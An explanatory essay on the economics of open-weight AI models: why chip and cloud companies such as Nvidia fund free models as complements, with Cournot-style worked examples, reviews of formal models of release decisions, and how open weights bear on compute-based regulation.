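# Why some AI companies push for open models: complementary goods and the control of computing power

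## Complementary goods, open weights and compute controls

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to the public. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's machines, and outsiders can use it only as a service. Training a strong model is expensive, yet some of the largest technology companies now give theirs away. In October 2026 Meta released a model with 816 billion weights, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

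Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, has plans on a similar scale. The Decoder, in *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, cited a financial filing and put the company's intended spending on open-weight models at $26 billion over five years. But according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the filings list the sum as agreements to rent cloud computing through 2031, and the rented machines also support Nvidia's general research and its own cloud service. Some of the money probably pays for things other than free models, though even a fraction of it would be a lot to spend on a product Nvidia gives away.

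The free models are also fairly close to the best paid ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each major open-weight release on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that score. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It also varies widely by task. In tests that Amazon (2026) published with the release, Ergo beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra by 74.2% to 71.2% on one set of software problems but lost by 21.3% to 67.9% on a set of scientific ones. Many customers can therefore use a free model in place of a paid one, so its developer gives up money they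 would have paid.

### Why a free product can pay

Economists sort related goods into substitutes and complements. Chicken is a substitute for beef because people buy more chicken when beef becomes more expensive. Complements are goods that people buy or use together, such as a flight and a hotel room for a trip to Miami. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people travel there, and hotels can fill more rooms or charge more for them without paying for the cut in airfares.

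These examples come from Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, who applied the idea to software in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Spolsky wanted to explain why large public companies, with duties to their shareholders, were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have for free. He reasoned that a company wants the complements of its product to be as cheap as possible. Their price reaches its lowest sustainable level when many competitors offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. Commoditizing a good means pushing it towards that state, and in his view smart companies try to commoditize whatever their customers buy alongside their own product.

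Price here means the total cost to the user, including setting up the product and learning to use it. Spolsky made this point against enthusiasts who thought economics didn't apply to free software, and it also applies to AI. A company that downloads Muse Spark Open pays nothing for the file, but it needs machines to run it on, and the money it spends on them is revenue for whoever supplies them. For desktop use, Meta suggests two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

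Spolsky's main example was Microsoft's rise. IBM built its personal computer from off-the-shelf parts and published the specifications so that other firms would compete to make memory cards, drives and printers for it. It licensed the operating system from Microsoft, which took care not to grant an exclusive licence. Compaq and many other manufacturers then used IBM's documentation to copy the whole machine, and Microsoft sold all of them the same software. IBM had set out to commoditize the add-ins, but the computer itself became a commodity. Competition pushed its price down year after year, and every buyer needed an operating system.

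Netscape is a less clear case. From 1994 it gave away its web browser to sell the server software that websites ran on, since the more people browsed, the more servers the web needed. But the browser was free only for non-commercial users. Jon Mittelhauser, one of Netscape's founders, later recalled that sales to businesses brought in a fair amount of revenue until Microsoft offered a rival browser free to everyone. The server business did not do especially well, and the company that bought Netscape dropped it. Netscape eventually published the browser's source code, which fits the theory, but Spolsky admitted that its managers more likely did not understand the technology and went along with their programmers. A release can match a strategy that nobody at the company had in mind, which is also a reason for caution when inferring motives from the AI releases of 2026.

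Sun Microsystems got the idea wrong. Sun made its money from hardware, so it had good reason to support free software, as it did. But it also promoted Java, which let a program run unchanged on any manufacturer's machine, so buyers had less reason to pay extra for a Sun. The company was helping to turn both software and hardware into commodities, and Spolsky asked where it expected to sit "when the music stops". Oracle agreed to buy Sun in 2009.

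How well these strategies work depends on how easily customers can switch. Spolsky thought hardware was easy to commoditize and software very hard, since a disk drive from one computer works in another, while even a free word processor takes time and is irritating to learn. AI models are software, but some large buyers treat them more like disk drives. According to Constellation Research's *Why enterprise AI leaders need to bank on open-source LLMs*, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, has called them commodities that his company can swap in and out, and has said the cheapest is the best. Benioff buys these models and would like to pay less for them, so his statement is a bargaining position as well as an observation.

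### Holding one layer and opening the others

Before Spolsky, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed this pattern at length in *Information Rules*, a business book of the late 1990s. Varian's course outline *The Information Economy* (1998) gives hardware and software, or a viewer and its content, as pairs of complements, and lists strategy towards the makers of complements alongside strategy towards competitors. Parker and Van Alstyne (2000) built a formal model of free products in *Information Complements, Substitutes, and Strategic Product Design*, and distinguished giving away a complement to raise one's own profits from giving away a substitute to lower a competitor's.

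The essayist Gwern states the idea in its most general form in *Laws of Tech*. Most technology products depend on a stack of layers, each necessary but none sufficient. A smartphone, for example, needs a radio, an operating system and applications, and the technology doesn't determine which supplier gets most of what the customer pays. One company can settle this by owning every layer, known as vertical integration, but that takes a great deal of capital, may attract competition authorities, and leaves the company exposed to nimbler specialists at each level. The alternative is to dominate one layer and foster so much competition in the neighbouring ones that prices there fall to cost and no rival grows strong enough to make demands. A company can do this one layer at a time, often just by releasing something it already owns. It may also do so defensively, because it fears that another firm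 will gain control of a layer it depends on.

The strategy has a drawback, which Gwern mentions in a footnote. Suppliers that make almost no profit cannot pay for research, so the company that benefits from their low prices may end up lending them money to develop what it needs, as Apple has done with makers of phone components. In AI, it is unclear who would pay to train the next model once models earn nothing.

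Stability AI, a developer of image-generation models, shows what can happen when a company gives away the product its business depends on. It paid for the Stable Diffusion models and released their weights, hoping to sell hosting and customization, but attracted few customers. According to Gwern, the gains went to specialized competitors, cheap cloud providers and hobbyists, and the chief executive lost his job when the investors' money ran out. Gwern contrasts this with companies such as Meta, Google and Nvidia, which release a great deal and earn their money from advertising or hardware, while OpenAI, which sells the use of its models, releases less. This pattern is also a prediction that can be checked against what companies do.

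For that purpose it helps to divide the AI industry into four layers.

| Layer | What customers pay for | Some of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei |
| Cloud computing | Rented machines, and models run as a service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Together AI, Fireworks AI |
| Models | Access to a model, where the developer charges for it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, Mistral |
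| Applications | Products built on top of models | Salesforce, ServiceNow, Replit, Meta |

Some firms belong in more than one row. Amazon designs chips, rents out machines and develops an open-weight model, Ergo. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon also sells access to it on Bedrock, its service for running models. The fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips at 2,200 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service, as Millward reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). Google is in every layer, and the theory gives conflicting predictions for its largest business, search advertising. Gwern remarks that AI complements a search engine until it replaces it, and then nobody sees the advertisements.

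### What a company gives away when it releases weights

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, train it further on their own data, and keep both the questions and the answers in-house. They can also become a host, running the model on their own machines and charging others to use it. Seven hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A closed model has no independent hosts. Its developer decides who may sell access to it, so it has much more say over the price.

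Users of open weights can alter the finished model but generally cannot rebuild it from scratch. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much, but not all, of the data. Full openness is rare among prominent releases. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

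Licences differ too. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users do nearly anything with the models, including sell them. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Others may have to pay, an arrangement that resembles Netscape's.

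A developer cannot take back an open release, whatever the licence. The operator of a closed model can cut off an abusive customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model from service. A developer that has released its weights can stop distributing them and sue people who break the terms, but it cannot delete existing copies or see how people use them. Safeguards built into the weights offer only partial protection, because the same further training that adapts a model to a company's documents can weaken its refusals. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the open release, and reported strong safeguards in every category of risk it measured, but those results cannot cover every modified version that other people will make.

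### Rules that work through computing power

This matters for compute controls, meaning policies that govern AI through the hardware and computation it needs. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping the most advanced AI chips to certain countries, chiefly China. Rules on data centres and cloud services restrict who may rent large amounts of computing power, or require operators to identify their customers. Training-compute thresholds place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. Chips and data centres are physical, costly and made or run by relatively few companies, which makes them easier for governments to regulate. A file of weights has none of these properties, although using it still takes hardware.

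Companies that sell this hardware are among the advocates of open release. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter, alongside Meta, Mistral, ServiceNow and others. The reasons they give concern public benefits. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August cites competition, wider access to AI and American control over the technology, and compares open weights to the open-source software that much of the computer industry relies on. Critics raise concerns about safety, as Reuters noted in *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026). They can also have commercial interests, since free models compete with paid ones. A commercial interest explains why a company might make an argument loudly and often, but the argument can still be right.

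The first question is which companies push for open release, and how much of their behaviour the economics of complements can explain. The second is whether compute controls would still work if these companies succeed. Free models might put dangerous capabilities beyond the reach of rules about chips, data centres and training runs, or those rules might remain mostly effective because the models still require hardware.

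## When giving a model away pays

Spolsky explained why companies want their complements to be cheap, but a company considering whether to fund a free model also needs to know how large the benefit would be and who would receive it. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the mathematics for this in 1838, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined that copper and zinc were useful only for making brass, and that one monopolist owned all the copper and another all the zinc. He showed that brass would then cost more than if one owner controlled both metals. A merger of the two monopolies would therefore help buyers as well as the owners, whereas a merger between two sellers of the same metal would normally hurt buyers.

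When the copper owner raises the price of copper, people buy less brass, so zinc sales fall too, but the zinc owner bears that loss. The zinc owner likewise ignores the effect on copper sales, and together they charge more than would maximize their combined profit. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, notes that competition authorities still use this idea. The European Commission's 2007 guidelines on mergers mention the "Cournot effect", meaning a merged company's incentive to cut its margins on complements that were priced separately before the merger.

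### The gain from a free model

In an AI version of this example, compute (the use of AI chips) replaces copper and an AI model replaces zinc. Each unit of AI service needs one unit of both, and buyers want 100 units minus the combined price. One company sells all the compute, another sells the only model, and neither has any costs. If the model's price is m, the compute seller earns the most by charging (100 − m)/2. The model seller follows the same rule in response to the price of compute, so each is charging its best price given the other's only when both charge 33.3.

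If the model becomes free, m is zero and the compute seller's best price rises to 50.

| | Two separate monopolists | Free model | One company owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 33.3 | 50 | |
| Price of the model | 33.3 | 0 | |
| Combined price | 66.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Units sold | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |
| Compute seller's earnings | 1,111 | 2,500 | 2,500 from both |
| Model seller's earnings | 1,111 | 0 | |
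| Buyers' surplus (value beyond what they pay) | 556 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

The compute seller gains 1,389. Of that, 1,111 used to go to the model seller, and only 278 is new profit for the two companies combined. Buyers also gain as much as they would if the companies merged. The compute seller could buy the model company for 1,111, give the model away and still be 278 better off. If it can develop an equally good model for less than 1,111, doing so and releasing it would achieve the same result for less money.

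### Who gains enough to pay

If the model costs K to develop, a monopolist in compute would pay any K below 1,389. A company with a share s of the compute market receives only that share of the gain, so the release pays only when 1,389s exceeds K. For a model costing 400, the company needs a share of more than about 29%. Nvidia's planned spending on open models is therefore easier to understand than the same spending by a small chip maker would be.

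Competition also shrinks the gain itself. The next table calculates by how much, using Cournot's better-known analysis of several sellers offering the same good. It assumes that equal compute sellers each decide how much capacity to offer, and that a single company sells the model until a free one replaces it.

| Number of equal compute sellers | Gain to all of them together | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|
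| 1 | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| 3 | 1,263 | 421 |
| 4 | 1,106 | 277 |
| 10 | 600 | 60 |

With three compute sellers, any one of them would gain from spending 400 on a free model by itself, but with four, none would. As the number of sellers grows further, the price of compute approaches its cost and the gain disappears. A seller without pricing power may sell more compute after a release, but it makes no profit on the extra sales.

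Scarcity is an exception because it can let small suppliers of compute, as well as large ones, benefit from free models, at least until somebody builds more capacity. Cournot also considered a component whose supply has a fixed limit, and found that taxing the other component lowers the limited one's price. A cheaper model should therefore make scarce compute more expensive. If the existing machines can serve only 33.3 units and the model is free, buyers will bid the price of compute up to 66.7. The machines' owners will then earn 2,222 between them, even if none of them is large enough to influence the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) raises the possibility that, in the longer term, Chinese chip makers will reach enough scale and performance to make the business of running models more competitive. That would weaken the incentive to fund free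 models, though it would make AI services cheaper.

A company that monopolises both layers has no such incentive. It already charges the combined price of 50 and earns 2,500, so releasing the model adds nothing. A release may also hurt the company, because anyone who can get suitable machines can then host the model and compete for its customers. No AI company monopolises both layers, but a company has less reason to release its model the closer it comes to doing so.

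### Free-riding

Free-riding means profiting from something that somebody else paid for. It is easy with released weights, because the developer cannot keep competitors from downloading them and one user's copy doesn't reduce what is available to others. Economists call a good with these two properties a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people have to contribute resources from those in which they have to restrain themselves, as with pollution. Paying for a free model is the first kind.

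The problem arises even between companies that don't compete. Suppose we add a third layer, so that chips, cloud services and the model each belong to a different monopolist. Cournot found that a product's price rises with the number of separately owned components, and here the combined price reaches 75. Each company charges 25 and earns 625. If the model becomes free, the chip maker and the cloud company each earn 1,111, or 486 more.

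If the model costs 600, neither will pay the full cost, because each would gain only 486, although their combined gain is 972. If it costs 400, either would be willing to pay and would come out 86 ahead. But each would keep the whole 486 if the other paid, so they may both wait. They could agree to split the cost. The developer could also recover some of the benefit by charging hosts a licence fee, but this would make the model less free.

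A company can gain from investing in a free product, even if others use it without contributing, when the investment adds enough to its own sales of a complementary product. Schmidtke (2006), in *Private Provision of a Complementary Public Good*, studied this as a reason for companies to invest in open-source software even though they cannot own the improvements. With ordinary public goods, one party's contribution tends to make the others contribute less. Reisinger, Ressner and colleagues (2012), in *Competition and Provision of Complementary Open Source Software*, found that investment by a new competitor or a government may instead lead every company in their model to invest more. The likely reason is that better free software enlarges the market for the products sold alongside it, which makes further improvement more valuable to each seller. For AI, this would mean that Amazon's release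 of Ergo need not make other companies less willing to fund open models, though the result comes from a preliminary paper on software, not data about AI.

### Quality gaps, rival models and repeated training

So far the free model has been a perfect replacement for the paid one. Suppose instead that every buyer would pay 20 more per unit for the closed model. Its developer can then charge 20 and keep all of its customers. The compute seller's best price is now 40, at which it sells 40 units and earns 1,600. Its gain from the free model falls from 1,389 to 489, so funding a model costing 400 pays only for a company that receives at least 82% of that gain. The free model may be worth funding even if nobody uses it, because its existence keeps the closed model's price down. If the gap in value is 33.3 or more, the free model has no effect, because the closed developer was already charging only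 33.3.

Buyers seem to see a large gap between open and closed models, or to find switching difficult. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, users have persistently paid several times the price of open models for closed ones. It attributes this to a combination of the cost of switching, differences between products, and some customers' desire for a supplier they can hold accountable, which a downloaded file cannot provide. A release also doesn't always lower prices. The same paper interprets the July 2026 launch of Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, as the arrival of another credible supplier at an existing price. However, use of both open and closed models grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, and demand for compute did not fall. This is consistent with models and compute being complements, although demand for AI was also growing for many other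 reasons.

The arithmetic also assumes that no free model exists yet. Once there is a good one, the price of models is already close to zero, and a second of the same quality earns the compute seller nothing. An American company might still fund a free model, even though the Chinese company Moonshot AI already gives one away, because some customers cannot use a Chinese model. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act, for example, would bar US federal agencies from using AI from countries designated as foreign adversaries, with some exceptions. The company might also want a model that suits its own hardware, or fear that Moonshot will stop releasing its best work. These reasons can justify a new model, but its value is only the improvement over what was already free.

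Finally, K is a recurring cost. As closed models improve, an existing free model becomes a worse replacement for them, and the compute seller's gain shrinks. To keep the gain, somebody must pay for training again. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly paid models lose their value, and finds that free models make them lose it faster. Over its sample, the gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones fell by about half. In its calculations, this raised the market share of alternatives to paid models from 19% to 39%, and roughly doubled the competitive pressure that technical progress puts on each paid model. Developers of closed models then have more reason to release new ones quickly. If they do, whoever funds the free alternative will have to spend more often to keep up.

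### A developer with applications of its own

Economists have built more detailed models of the decision to release, but most give the developer no complement to sell. Of three recent ones, only the model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) includes a complement. Its developer owns a share of the applications that run on language models, and these applications earn more as the language model improves. The developer's language model is at least as good as the best free alternative, and in each period the developer can either release it permanently or keep it closed for the time being.

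A developer that keeps its model closed earns money from its own applications and from other application companies' licence fees. It can still release the model later, and keeping that option is part of the value of staying closed. But in the meantime only the developer's own work improves the model. Outsiders who find the licence too expensive use a free alternative and improve that instead.

If the developer releases the model, it permanently gives up licence fees, and outsiders start to improve the model alongside its own staff. The model's quality in the next period equals its present quality plus separate contributions from the computing power the developer uses and the computing power everyone else uses. The developer compares the total value of releasing the model with that of keeping it closed, discounting later profits.

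Releasing the model helps the developer's own applications because the model then improves faster. It does not lower their costs, since they use the model without paying for it whether or not it is released. Unlike Cournot's mechanism, this one can give a company with both models and applications a reason to release even though there is no double mark-up left to remove.

Habibi proves that if neither releasing a model nor keeping it closed is always worth more to the developer, the choice depends on the developer's lead over the free alternative. The developer releases the model if that lead is below a threshold and otherwise keeps it closed, because a large lead makes licences valuable. A developer that stays closed also charges less than the price that would maximise its current income, because the lower price keeps customers away from the free alternative and so slows that alternative's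 improvement.

A developer's willingness to release a model also depends on its share of the applications. In Habibi's simulations, companies with hardly any applications have little use for a better model and prefer the licence fees. Companies with a moderate share are willing to release even with a larger lead. Those that own most of the applications are less willing, since outsiders can add little to what they do themselves. Similarly, an engineer or researcher interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that start-ups are unlikely to release their models because access to the model is their main product.

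Habibi's simulations also suggest why a company might change its position on regulation. When outsiders are good at improving open models, the developer's own model is worth more if its lead is small, but less if its lead is large. So a company could sincerely support open development while it is catching up and later have a financial reason to lobby for restrictions, even if the risks have not changed. The numbers in the simulations are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

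Some evidence supports the model's main predictions. In Habibi's data on language models, a model that scored ten points above the best open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. After allowing for quality, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model openly.

The assumption that outsiders help is harder to confirm. Habibi compared the activity of language-model researchers and other programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity increased by 40% to 140%, depending on the method, but it was already rising before the release, and the data don't show who used LLaMA. More activity also doesn't necessarily help the original developer. A company that adapts an open-weight model privately isn't obliged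 to share what it learns, and may use it to compete with the developer's own applications.

### When the law defines openness

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study how legal definitions of "open source" affect what developers release. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from some documentation and disclosure duties, unless the developer charges for the model. Under a strict definition, developers might publish more to qualify for the exemption, or they might decide not to try.

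In this economic model, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist company then adapts it for a particular use. The two bargain over how to divide the revenue. A regulator sets the level at which an AI model counts as open, and a developer below that level pays a penalty, which represents the cost of complying with the rules for closed models. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist. It also means the developer loses licence revenue and spends more on documentation and safety, but saves on hosting and gains some reputation.

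A developer that would otherwise keep its model closed will open it only if the penalty is greater than the required level of openness multiplied by the developer's net loss from opening completely. If the developer would lose 10 by opening completely, the penalty must be above 5 when the required level is 0.5, and above 8 when it is 0.8. A regulator that makes its definition of openness stricter without raising the penalty may therefore end up with less openness.

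The rule's effect depends on the model's initial quality. For weak models, a suitable rule can benefit both companies, because the specialist's improvements are worth more than the licence revenue the developer gives up. The developer might not open the model without the rule, because the penalty also shifts the bargain so that the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. For strong models, the rule can still lead to more openness and better adapted products, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the definition of openness is too demanding, the developer either keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off, or withdraws the model.

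The developer in Qiu and colleagues' analysis has no complement to sell. Its only reward for openness is reputation, which they represent as a small fraction of revenue. If sales of chips or cloud services brought in more than the developer lost by opening its model, it would open the model even without a penalty. The same legal definition could therefore decide whether a start-up publishes its model but have no effect on a chip maker's release. The analysis also leaves out competition between developers and the safety risks of more capable models, so it cannot show which definition would be best overall.

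### The openness trap

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues ask a related question about developers that can change their prices in response to a rule. Their economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and an application company adapts the developer's AI model for its users. In the second, a new developer offers a competing AI model at a low fee, and the application company decides whether to switch.

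Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, which increases its use. But published tools and technical details also make the competing model easier to adopt later. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because the application company gets better at working with that model the more it uses it, and in the basic version none of this knowledge carries over to the competitor. The company stays with the first model if its first-period use multiplied by k, the strength of this learning, is at least as large as the level of openness.

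This leaves the established developer with three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens everything and accepts that the customer will leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to hold on to the customer. In Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even if the model is quite open. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, in which the application company earns 5 per unit of use.

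| Strategy | Strength of learning, k | First fee | First-period openness | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 (full) | Competitor |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Established developer |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Established developer |

So stronger learning first makes the developer much less open and then more open again. Suppose a government requires full openness. A developer using Harvest already complies. One using Defend has to open up but keeps its fee the same, and total welfare rises. But a developer using Dominate can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee to win future business. It switches to Harvest and raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. When k is 0.26, the application company then cuts its first-period work on the product from 5.4 to 3.1.

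Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this early loss exceeds the later benefit of a competing model that is easier to adapt. In the example, the trap occurs only when k is above about 0.257, the top third of the range for Dominate. In a very similar example with k at 0.26, a small additional running cost of 0.25 per unit turns the loss into a gain. The trap can also disappear if the application company's experience carries over to other models. The model shows that a mandate could backfire, but nobody has measured k for real AI products, so it gives little indication of how often that would happen.

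The same response by developers can defeat a subsidy. In another of the paper's examples, a government pays 0.5 towards each unit of use, and for some values of k the developer responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and becoming less open. After the subsidy, the application company pays 2 instead of 0.8. The paper also qualifies Cournot's favourable view of mergers. A merger between the developer and the application company removes the fee between them, but also the freedom to switch to a competitor. When learning is weak, losing that freedom can outweigh the gain from removing the fee.

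Like Qiu and colleagues, they do not include a separate complement. The developer's only income is the fee for access to its own model. Their main example is Alibaba, which releases its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud service. They leave out independent hosts and customers who run the weights themselves. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, since a developer would find it hard to combine full openness with a high fee if other companies could host the same weights for less. Their results fit best where customers depend on the developer's own service. A company that sells chips to every host would earn money whichever model the application company chose, so it would have much less reason to restrict openness to keep that customer.

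## Why chip makers want free models

Nvidia is the closest match to the compute seller in Cournot's example. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs. If cheaper models lead people to buy more chips, Nvidia makes a large profit on the extra sales.

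Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor free models because they leave customers more money for computing. A bank that switches from OpenAI's service to a free model, for example, can spend its whole AI budget on computing. Fortune (2026), reporting on the open letter that Nvidia signed in July, noted that open-weight models could raise chip sales by spreading the use of AI around the world.

Nvidia also has reason to spread its sales across many customers instead of relying on a few large ones. *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026) explains that much of the demand for AI computing comes from a few large AI companies and cloud operators, and that some of them are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. If a customer that accounts for 20% of sales moves half of its work to its own chips, Nvidia loses a tenth of its revenue. Even threatening to do so helps the customer negotiate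 a lower price. A hospital or a car maker buys far too little to recover the cost of designing a chip. It also cannot afford to develop a large AI model, but with a free one it can still build its own AI service and become a buyer of computing.

Free models may also keep programmers on Nvidia's hardware. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that if the company offers developers the best platform, they will choose its chips for both current and future projects, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider*. Training its own models also helps Nvidia design better hardware. In Nvidia's *Open Secret*, the company credits this work with NVFP4, a format that stores each weight in four bits instead of the more usual sixteen and now influences the design of its future systems.

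In public, Nvidia puts more weight on the benefits to others. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) quotes Briski as saying that every company and country needs strong open models to improve safety and security, speed up innovation and have something dependable to build on. Nvidia could believe this and also profit from open models.

### Nemotron and its coalition

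Nvidia's open language models are called Nemotron. The largest so far is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and came out in June 2026. Smaller 3.5 models followed, including Lightning, with 30 billion weights, and Bolt, with 74 billion. In August, employees told the news site The Information that the largest model of the next generation, Nemotron 4, would have at least a trillion weights and might be ready by late autumn. On 1 December Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices for AI agents, and announced that the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, would arrive in early 2027.

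Nvidia publishes more than most developers. According to its download page, Lightning carries the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, a permissive licence designed to cover data and code as well as weights. Unsloth AI's repackaged copy of Bolt, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, lists Nvidia's data for both initial training and later refinement among its datasets. A company with enough computing power can therefore repeat much of Nvidia's work, or change the method and train something different. Nvidia also used Alibaba's Qwen to improve its training data, and DeepSeek's R1 led it to create datasets for teaching models to reason.

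Nvidia also promises regular releases. Briski argued that developers cannot rely on a model with no planned successor, and pointed out that OpenAI had gone more than five years between open releases. A business that expects its free model to fall behind may prefer to pay for a closed one from the start.

Other companies share some of the work. In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight founding members: Mistral AI, Sarvam, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Black Forest Labs, LangChain, Perplexity and Cursor (Nvidia, 2026). They agreed to develop a model together, train it on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service and release it. The start-up Prime Intellect has since supplied 300,000 simulated environments in which Nemotron 4 can practise tasks, and cybersecurity companies joined later in the year.

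This arrangement eases the free-rider problem. None of the start-ups gains enough from a free model to pay for one, but each has data or expertise that costs it little to share. Nvidia can supply the expensive computing. Members such as Cursor and Perplexity sell applications, so a better free model gives them a cheaper input. Mistral is in a more awkward position because it develops its own models and is now helping to improve a free alternative to them.

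### What the $26 billion covers

The $26 billion that The Decoder described as spending on open models probably comes from Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 October 2025. In that report, Nvidia disclosed $26 billion of commitments under multi-year agreements for cloud services. It expected to pay $1 billion in the following quarter, $6 billion in each of the next two financial years, $5 billion and $4 billion in the two years after that, and $4 billion in the 2031 financial year or later. Both the sum and the period match the press reports.

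But Nvidia described the purpose of the $26 billion in cloud commitments only as research and development and DGX Cloud. It is unknown how much of the money pays for Nemotron. The total has since grown to about $27 billion in January 2026 and $29 billion by August, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. It could still fall, because the cloud companies may cancel some of the capacity or sell it to somebody else. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the three months to April 2026, so $26 billion is roughly one year of research spending at that rate, spread over more than five years.

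Nvidia also gets some of the money back, because it rents machines from cloud companies that bought the chips from Nvidia, and its rent helps pay for those purchases. The real cost to Nvidia may therefore be lower than the commitments suggest, but its sales also look healthier than they would if outsiders were renting the machines.

If free models did cost Nvidia the whole $26 billion, it would need about $35 billion of extra chip sales to recover the money at a gross margin of 75%. Over five years, that is $7 billion a year, or about 1.5% of its revenue at the rate of late 2026. This leaves out salaries and other costs, but even if they doubled the total, free models would need to raise sales by only 3%.

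Nvidia made a clearer bet on open models when it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and cloud company, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia keeps this promise, it will profit from the purchase mainly when more people use open models, though it could still make its own chips the easiest option.

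Huang resigned in November, before the purchase was complete. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company while the board looks for a successor. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 less than three weeks after he resigned, so the open-model programme seems to have survived his departure, at least for now.

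### Teaching others to build models

In August 2026, Lambert, who helped develop the fully open Olmo models, compared Nvidia's strategy with Meta's in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. Both companies are commoditizing a complement. Meta supplies finished models, which take sales from companies that charge for theirs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia publishes data and training code as well as models, because it wants many companies to build their own.

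Releasing a training recipe can lead people to buy more chips than releasing only a finished model. If a thousand companies download one finished model, they need machines to run it, but only its developer needed machines to train it. If some of them train their own models from Nvidia's recipe, they also buy or rent computing power for training. A good finished model might even reduce demand for training, because companies that would have developed something similar no longer need to.

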